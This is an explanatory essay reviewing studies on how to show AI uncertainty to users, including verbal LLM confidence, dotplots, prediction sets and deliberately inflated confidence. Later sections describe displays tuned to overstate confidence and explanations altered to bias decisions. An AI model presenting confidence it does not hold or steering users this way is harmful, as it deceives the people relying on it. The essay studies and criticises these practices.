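Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words, if at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can tell from a chatbot's wording when its answer is probably right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. Summarizing it for UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers said there is "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know."

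The researchers showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models. The answers usually came with explanations, and participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

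| Model | Using the model's own confidence | Using people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the questions correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. People used to better answers from chatbots had reason to expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions less easily explains why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

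In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some answers gave no reasons. People were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. However, long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

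People in this experiment saw all three phrases many times and only had to rank them. They could do that without agreeing on what percentage each phrase stands for.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. For all three models, people's estimates on these responses were closer to the truth, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was a simulation of a chatbot whose wording always matches its confidence, and nobody actually used one. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more.

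The matched wording did not improve participants' answers. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51% of the questions right, and the model got 52%. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Most of them didn't know the subject, so a warning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one, whereas a doctor who reads "I am not sure this is benign" can order a biopsy.

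Asking a model to sound unsure can introduce errors into its explanation. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to express doubt, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Putting "I am not sure" before an unchanged explanation would avoid this.

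The exact wording may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Matched wording also requires a good confidence figure from the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's accuracy well from its internal activity, even when nobody had asked about confidence. The pattern they used was almost unrelated to the one that determined the model's stated confidence. A developer with access to the model's internals could therefore choose honest wording more easily than a user could get it by asking.

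### Icon arrays and dotplots

An icon array is a grid of small figures, one for each case. For "72% benign", 72 of 100 figures would have one colour and 28 another. Seeing the 28 makes it harder to read the prediction as a definite "benign". *When (ish) is My Bus* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) cites a review in which icon arrays improved the accuracy of people's judgements about health risks. An array can also show natural frequencies, for example by marking which of the women with positive mammograms have cancer.

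The array still needs a caption saying who the 100 figures are. It could also lead people to mistake a probability for an amount. If a designer puts dots beside the photograph, a patient might think that 28 dark dots mean 28% of her mole is diseased. Figures shaped like people would probably be safer.

Kay and colleagues developed a similar display, the quantile dotplot, for programs that predict a quantity, such as the number of minutes until a bus arrives. Such a program gives a probability to every possible arrival time, usually shown as a density plot, a curve that is higher at more likely times. To find the chance of an arrival within ten minutes, readers must compare areas under the curve. A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with, say, 20 stacked dots, each representing a 5% chance. If three dots lie to the left of the ten-minute mark, the chance is 3 in 20.

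In a survey of 541 people, mostly users of a bus app, those estimates were about 1.15 times more precise with 20 dots than with the curve, an improvement of only one to three percentage points. A plot with 100 dots was no better than the curve, perhaps because people didn't bother to count so many. With 20 dots, people were also slightly more confident when their estimates were more accurate, which was not true of the other displays.

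Fernandes and colleagues tested whether these plots improve decisions. They asked 408 people to choose when to leave for a bus and paid them according to how well they chose. Participants earned coins for time spent on something pleasant and lost coins for waiting at the stop. Each person made up to 40 choices and saw the result of each. By the end, people with 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment did nearly as well.

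Some people instead read a sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. The 60% and 99% versions helped, but people who read the 85% version hardly improved with practice. This may partly be chance, since there is no obvious reason for the middle figure to do worst. With a sentence, the designer has to pick one level of risk for everybody, whereas with the dots readers can choose their own.

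These results don't apply directly to the mole program. With only two classes, "72% benign, 28% malignant" is the whole distribution, and a dotplot of it would be an icon array. If engineers had tested the 72% on only 25 moles, a dotplot could show how uncertain that figure is, but the doctor might mistake each dot for a mole. She would also need instructions. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people thought quantile dotplots looked vaguer than density plots until the researchers explained how the dotplots work.

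Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested pictures of uncertainty with actual classifiers that predicted, for example, whether a student would pass a class or whether someone was a good credit risk. In the first experiment, with 445 people, those who saw the prediction and its uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only the prediction. In the second, several ways of showing the uncertainty worked about equally well. Including a classifier's uncertainty may therefore matter more than how it is drawn.

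The benefit might be smaller with a real system. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers ran the classifier on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. They say they used the correct answers to make sure the results were well calibrated, but a deployed system doesn't have those answers. Their check also doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated. They found that predictions were right when the average squared error was below about 0.25. But with two possible answers, a prediction is right when it gives the true answer a probability above 0.5, and the squared error is then always below 0.25, so this finding is true almost by definition.

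According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a study found that the best display for understanding effect sizes may not be the best for making decisions.

### Prediction sets

A program can also show several possible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. A prediction set is a list of labels that should include the true one at a chosen rate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, give the standard requirement:

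P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is the case, such as a photograph, Y is its true label, C(X) is the set the program displays, and α is the error rate the designer accepts. If α is 0.1, the set's coverage, which is how often it contains the true label, must be at least 90%.

Engineers usually build such sets with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a program sorts skin lesions into harmless moles, melanomas and basal-cell carcinomas, another type of skin cancer. Engineers take 99 lesions with known diagnoses that the program hasn't seen. For each one, they subtract from 1 the probability the program gave to the true label, so a high result means the program did badly. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th result is 0.80. For each new lesion, the program then lists every label with a probability above 1 − 0.80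 = 0.20.

| Lesion | Harmless mole | Melanoma | Basal-cell carcinoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Harmless mole |
| B | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | Harmless mole, melanoma |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | All three |

The doctor can see at once that the prediction is less certain for lesion C than for lesion A. The set for lesion B has two labels, so it is also hard to misread as a definite "harmless". The method doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but it assumes that new lesions come from the same mix as the 99. Moving the program from a clinic to whole-body screening would break that assumption.

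The 90% is an average over all lesions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 lesions are harmless and 100 are cancers. If the sets include the true label for 846 of the harmless lesions and 54 of the cancers, coverage is 90%, but the sets leave out the correct diagnosis for 46 of the 100 cancers. A doctor who thinks her patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis is again using the wrong reference class.

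Sets also hide the probabilities. Someone who sees "harmless mole, melanoma" for lesion B might think the two are equally likely. The problem is more worrying for lesion A, whose set contains only "harmless mole". If its probabilities are calibrated, the chance of melanoma is 14%, and a doctor who removes any mole with more than a 10% chance of melanoma should remove this one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes more generally that there is no single best way to use a prediction set when making a decision.

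Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial of these sets, publishing their plan in advance. People identified objects photographed from odd angles, the emotion in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most probable labels, and others saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, and nobody saw the model's probabilities. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three.

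The researchers attribute people's better results with conformal sets to what a set's size tells them about uncertainty, but shorter lists may be enough to explain the improvement. The conformal sets for objects contained 1.68 labels on average. Someone who picked at random from them would be right more than half the time, compared with about 32% for the lists of three. People could therefore have done better without realising that a longer list means more doubt.

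The trial had no group that saw a single prediction, which is what most programs show. For objects, the model's top choice was right 83% of the time, so such a group might have done well. Cresswell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Babbar and others that did compare sets with single predictions, but it included some images chosen because the single prediction was wrong. This gave sets an unfair advantage and invalidated the coverage guarantee. It is therefore unclear whether a doctor would decide better with a set than with a single prediction such as "72% benign".

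### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A chatbot's answer may contain several claims, some much more reliable than others. Users can't tell from a single confidence figure which claims to check, and some read it as the share of the answer that is accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether giving more detail than a single figure helps. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept an answer.

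Everyone saw the same answers, but the uncertainty display differed between four groups of 48. One group saw no display, and another saw a single bar for the whole answer. The third group saw a display that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw red shading on the words the model had given low probabilities.

The shaded words made people agree with the AI slightly more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% without any display. By the study's estimates, agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people's accuracy did not improve.

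The shading shows how predictable a word was, not whether a claim is true. A model may give "often" and "usually" similar probabilities when either would be correct, and give a wrong dose a high probability. Readers who take unshaded words for verified facts would trust the dose. The researchers didn't ask people what they thought the shading meant, so this explanation is only a guess.

The display of separate arguments had a different effect. People searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34% without any display, and followed fewer links. They mostly skipped searches they didn't need, since they searched in 34% of cases when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no display.

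Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant who described checking everything carefully still got half the questions wrong. Besides their level of detail, the displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty. A clearer way of showing the separate arguments might have worked better.

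### Teaching users about the system's limits

If every display needs some explanation, a short introduction might prevent several misreadings at once. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of this idea with 418 British adults and a skin-lesion classifier. For each of 15 lesions, people saw a melanoma score, a coloured map of the parts of the picture that influenced the score, and a reliability score for how closely the picture resembled the classifier's training data. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

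Before starting, people got one of five introductions. The first had no example predictions, the second had two confident ones, the third had two unconfident ones, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the score a lot even though the lesion was the same.

Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference. Compared with the introduction without examples, the warning had a small and inconsistent effect on people's ratings of individual predictions. It had no lasting effect on their general trust in the system after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how far people's ratings of individual predictions were from the AI's actual performance, while the set of 15 lesions each person happened to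 see explained more than 30%.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system matters more than what people learn beforehand, but this probably overstates how much people noticed. If everybody rated the AI's accuracy at 70%, someone whose cases it got 75% right would be off by 5 points, and someone whose cases it got 45% right would be off by 25. The choice of lesions would explain a lot of the error even if nobody had noticed how well the AI was doing. In the ratings, the choice of lesions explained only 6 to 7% of the variation.

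People's judgements did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since they never found out which diagnoses were right. The bus passengers saw the result of each choice and improved over 40 decisions, as did the people who judged an AI's claims about coloured dots. Practice on cases with known outcomes therefore looks more promising than an introduction, and a hospital could use old biopsies for this practice.

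The reliability score might also need explaining. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. A user could easily read the 11 as an 11% chance that the prediction was right, but it means that the picture was unlike those the program had learned from.

### Which display suits which misreading

The table matches each misreading of a probability with the display that seems most likely to prevent it.

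| Misreading | Display that may help | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reference class | A percentage or count that names the cases, such as "of moles with this score" | Weak: people prefer it, but the experiments changed several things at once |
| Hearing a probability as yes or no | An icon array showing both outcomes, or a prediction set | Moderate for icon arrays in health; weak for sets, with no fair comparison against single predictions |
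| Taking a probability for an amount | Plain text such as "chance of cancer, not its severity", without shading | Weak: indirect evidence from weather forecasts |
| Taking "confident" to mean "already checked" | A separate note of what the system has checked, with links | Untested |
| Reversing a conditional probability | Natural frequencies, in text or as an icon array | Strong in written problems, though most people still get them wrong |
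| Ignoring how many cases lie behind the number | The actual count, such as "18 out of 25", or a dotplot of the likely range | Weak for counts; dotplots help with bus times but are untested for this purpose |

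## Whether to adjust the displayed number to suit its readers

Every display in the table leaves the classifier's probability unchanged, and none addresses misweighting. A doctor may fully understand "90% benign" and still act as if it were 71%, the weight for 90% on the gambling curve. A designer who expects this could instead show her whatever percentage would make her act as she should at 90%.

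### Running the curve backwards

With g at 0.61, the designer needs the p for which w(p) = 0.90. Trying 95% gives a weight of 0.79, which is too low, and 99% gives 0.91, which is slightly too high. The answer is 98.75%, so the screen would show a true 90% as about 99%. Other values follow in the same way:

| True probability | Number to display |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 28% | 23% |
| 50% | 65% |
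| 72% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

The adjusted probabilities no longer add up to 100%. If a mole is 72% likely to be benign, the display shows either "91% benign" or "23% malignant", depending on which class the designer mentions, and these add up to 114%. A doctor who reads "91% benign" and subtracts will conclude that the chance of cancer is 9%, when it is 28%.

The result also depends heavily on g. If g is 0.71, a true 90% is displayed as 97%, which implies a 3% chance of cancer instead of 1.25%.

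### Advice made overconfident on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, learned the adjustment from data instead of taking it from a theory. They first had 246 people answer questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph showed. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. They moved it about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the marker and another to predict how far. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve the predicted final answers. If A is the log-odds of the answer that the advice favours, the formula is

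displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is the same as the original. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 70% is displayed as 86%, and no advice is shown with less than 73% confidence. The best β was large, so even low-confidence advice was shown with fairly high confidence. The adjustment never changed which answer was favoured.

The researchers tested this on new participants, 50 for each of four tasks, who saw either the original or the inflated confidence. The inflated confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it added 8.5 percentage points for dating paintings and 1.7 for recognising cities. The improvement was significant across both countries (p = 0.009).

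However, the advice on the paintings was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% of the time, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores. In the city experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, and an overconfident display reduced the benefit of the advice. Inflating the displayed confidence therefore seems to help when the AI is much more accurate than its users, and a designer can't assume that when the users are dermatologists.

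The "AI" in the first study was an average of earlier participants' answers. Such averages are often too cautious, so some of the added confidence may have made the number more accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display "can mislead the user" and don't recommend it for practical use yet.

### Correcting forecasts of rain and repayment

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested the inverted curve with g set to 0.71, which an earlier survey had estimated for Americans. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone learned the outcome after each case.

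One group saw the neural network's raw probabilities, and three others saw them calibrated, corrected, or both. A fifth group saw numbers like the calibrated and corrected ones, but with random outcomes.

People's ratings followed the predictions most closely when the numbers were both calibrated and corrected. The correlation between ratings and predictions was significantly higher in this group than in every other, except the group shown uncalibrated but corrected numbers in the loan experiment. Calibration without the correction made almost no difference, perhaps because the uncalibrated network was only six to nine percentage points off on average. People's stated trust in the system was about the same for every version except the random one.

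A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. The correction pushes most numbers towards the ends of the scale, and people may respond to more extreme numbers with more extreme ratings, which alone can raise the correlation. The random group was meant to rule this out, but those participants could see that the forecasts were worthless and had good reason to ignore them. Comparing bonuses between groups would have been a better test, because the loan officers earned them for good decisions, but Nizri and colleagues report only the overall average, $0.31.

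The researchers' formula also adjusts probabilities too much at the top of the scale. The exact inverse has no simple form, so they used an approximation. It turns a true 90% into 99.8% instead of 97%, and a true 95% into 100.7%, which they presumably capped.

### Fitting the program's confidence to the doctor's

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, blame a different problem. A doctor usually has her own opinion before she sees the program's, and a calibrated score can fit badly with it. In this invented example, the program gives each of 400 moles a 20% or 40% chance of being malignant:

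| Doctor's own suspicion | Malignant among moles scored 20% | Malignant among moles scored 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 of 150 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| High | 34 of 50 (68%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| All moles | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The bottom row shows that the program is calibrated. But among moles the doctor finds suspicious, those with higher scores are less likely to be cancer. This could happen if the program uses only the picture. When a mole looks harmless and the doctor is still worried, she probably knows something else, such as how fast it has grown. If urgent surgery is worthwhile only when the chance of cancer is above 60%, she should operate on the suspicious moles scored 20% and not on those scored 40%. A sensible doctor wouldn't guess this rule, because it treats a higher score as a sign of lower risk.

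Their condition, called alignment, rules such cases out. Let h be the doctor's confidence that the mole is malignant before she sees the program's output, b the program's confidence, and Y = 1 a malignant mole. Then, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)

Human-aligned calibration adds a condition to ordinary calibration. If the doctor's confidence that a mole is cancerous and the program's predicted probability are both at least as high for one group of moles as for another, cancer must be at least as common in the first group.

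Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the program is perfectly calibrated, but nobody who trusts higher scores more can make the best decisions. With perfect alignment, a person can always trust higher scores more and still make the best decisions. If alignment is slightly imperfect, the resulting loss in decision quality is at most proportional to the misalignment.

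Calibrating the program separately for each level of the doctor's suspicion is enough for alignment. In the example, the screen would show 4%, 10%, 68% or 50%, and she could operate whenever the number was above 60%.

These numbers are adjusted to the reader, but they are still true. The 68% is the share of moles that were cancerous within a narrower reference class, those that had this score and also worried her this much. The method requires her to record her suspicion before she sees the score, and the designer needs many past cases with known outcomes at each level of suspicion. If she treats the 68% as an independent second opinion and adds her own suspicion to it, she counts that suspicion twice.

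Evidence that alignment improves decisions is still limited. The two researchers reanalysed 15,063 answers from the experiments with paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. People who received advice did better than the AI alone only in the cities task, where alignment was best, but four tasks are too few to establish a trend.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. For one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that the AI's calibrated confidence was poorly aligned with the participants' own. Another group saw equally skewed cards but a realigned AI confidence, and chose the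 better colour only about two percentage points more often. Groups with less misleading cards did at least 15 points better when their first guess was wrong, but they had seen different evidence, so their results don't show what changing the display could achieve.

Alignment may also make a program easier to learn. If a doctor has four levels of suspicion and the program can show 100 percentages, she may need to learn what to do in 400 combinations. With alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that the difficulty of learning then no longer grows with the number of percentages the program can show. The proof assumes that she finds out the truth about every case, but she doesn't for moles she leaves alone.

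### Good decisions or true numbers

The main argument for raising the number is that patients benefit from good decisions, not from accurate percentages. If a calibrated "90%" leads to needless surgery and "99%" doesn't, showing "99%" is better for the patient. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare the adjustment to a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. Its defenders can add that no display is neutral, since even equivalent phrasings such as "correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%" may lead to different choices.

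One objection to adjusting the number is that it is dishonest, because "99% benign" is false if ten of every 100 such moles are cancers. This matters in practice because the doctor uses the number for more than one decision. She may repeat it to the patient, who will think the risk is about a tenth of what it is. If the clinic adds up the scores of 1,000 such moles to plan its surgery, it will expect 10 cancers instead of 100.

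The error also persists when she adds her own evidence. In the earlier example, a mole's growth lowered a true 90% to 69%. If she started from 99%, the same growth would lower it only to 96%. The adjustment works only if she underweights the number as expected every time, and it harms her most when she reasons correctly.

She may also have good reason to be cautious. If she treats 90% as low because missing a cancer is so serious, a designer who shows her 99% instead has overruled her judgement without telling her.

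### Readers who differ and readers who learn

A single correction can't suit everyone. In the coloured-dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, the average participant at first took 90% confidence almost at face value, so needed little correction. By their formula, that person would take 99% to mean about 98%. But people differed greatly at the start in how strongly they responded to confidence, with a standard deviation of 1.8 around a mean of 0.69. A designer could fit the displayed number to each person, but then two doctors discussing the same mole might see different percentages for it.

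Readers who see outcomes can also learn to correct for the adjustment, as participants with an overconfident AI did within 50 trials. If the designer raises the number again to compensate, readers have to learn a new correction.

Readers may also lose trust in the system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to ten cents on whether an AI's answer was right. Those who saw five confident wrong answers in a row after ten ordinary rounds bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who never saw such errors. Their bets were right 78% of the time instead of 89%, and their trust recovered very slowly. Errors from an inflated display would usually be more spread out, so the damage might be smaller. But if the system displays 90% as 99%, those answers will be wrong ten times as often as a reader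 expects. Vodrahalli's participants got no feedback on individual questions, so that experiment couldn't detect this loss of trust.

The best adjustment also depends on the purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. Some saw calibrated probabilities, some saw overly cautious ones, and others saw only the AI's label. Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, reducing their error on the study's measure from 0.063 to 0.041. Their judgments became less extreme in general, but they didn't become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. A display that trains novices may need to understate confidence, while Vodrahalli's display overstated it to improve the decision at hand, so a hospital can't get both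 benefits from one altered number.

### The same method used for persuasion

A designer who can predict how people respond to a display can steer them towards right or wrong answers. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model on how 272 people responded to an AI's predictions and explanations, then used it to alter the explanations shown to new participants while leaving the predictions unchanged. People made better decisions on most of the four tasks when the explanations were altered to help them, and less fair decisions when the explanations were altered to encourage bias, such as expecting black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. Participants generally didn't notice anything odd about the explanations.

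Nobody has run the same test on probabilities, but Vodrahalli's procedure would need only a different target. A clinic that earns money from removals could tune the displayed chance of cancer to increase them. Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should ban such manipulation or allow it when the intentions are good. An exception for good intentions would be hard to police, because nobody can tell a designer's intentions from a percentage. A rule that 90% must mean 90 out of 100 is much easier to enforce, since an inspector can compare the scores with biopsy results.

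### Disclosure and true numbers

One reply to the honesty objection is to tell readers about the adjustment. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends doing this in teaching displays and keeping the calibrated probability available. This seems workable in a lesson, because a student can benefit from an exercise even when they know it is artificial.

Disclosing the adjustment is harder when the doctor has to make a decision. If the screen shows "99% (measured rate: 90%)", she can ignore the first number, and the adjustment achieves nothing. If it shows only that the number has been raised, she has to guess by how much. She may also lose faith in the program's diagnoses, just as participants in the city experiment lost faith in their program when they learned that its confidence was off.

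A better option is to leave the number unadjusted and help with the decision directly. For the car park, the screen could show: "Chance of freezing: 10.56%. Average loss if you salt: 8.9 points. Average loss if you don't: 10.6 points." The caretaker would no longer have to judge whether 10.56% is high enough to justify salting. For the mole, the screen could show that 28 of 100 moles with this score are malignant and that the clinic removes any mole with more than a 10% chance of cancer.

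Somebody still has to choose that 10%, and patients may disagree about it, but they can see the choice and challenge it. A doctor in a hurry might read only the recommendation and treat it as a definite diagnosis. None of the experiments on adjusted numbers tested a display like this, so we don't know whether it would improve decisions as much as inflated confidence did for the paintings.
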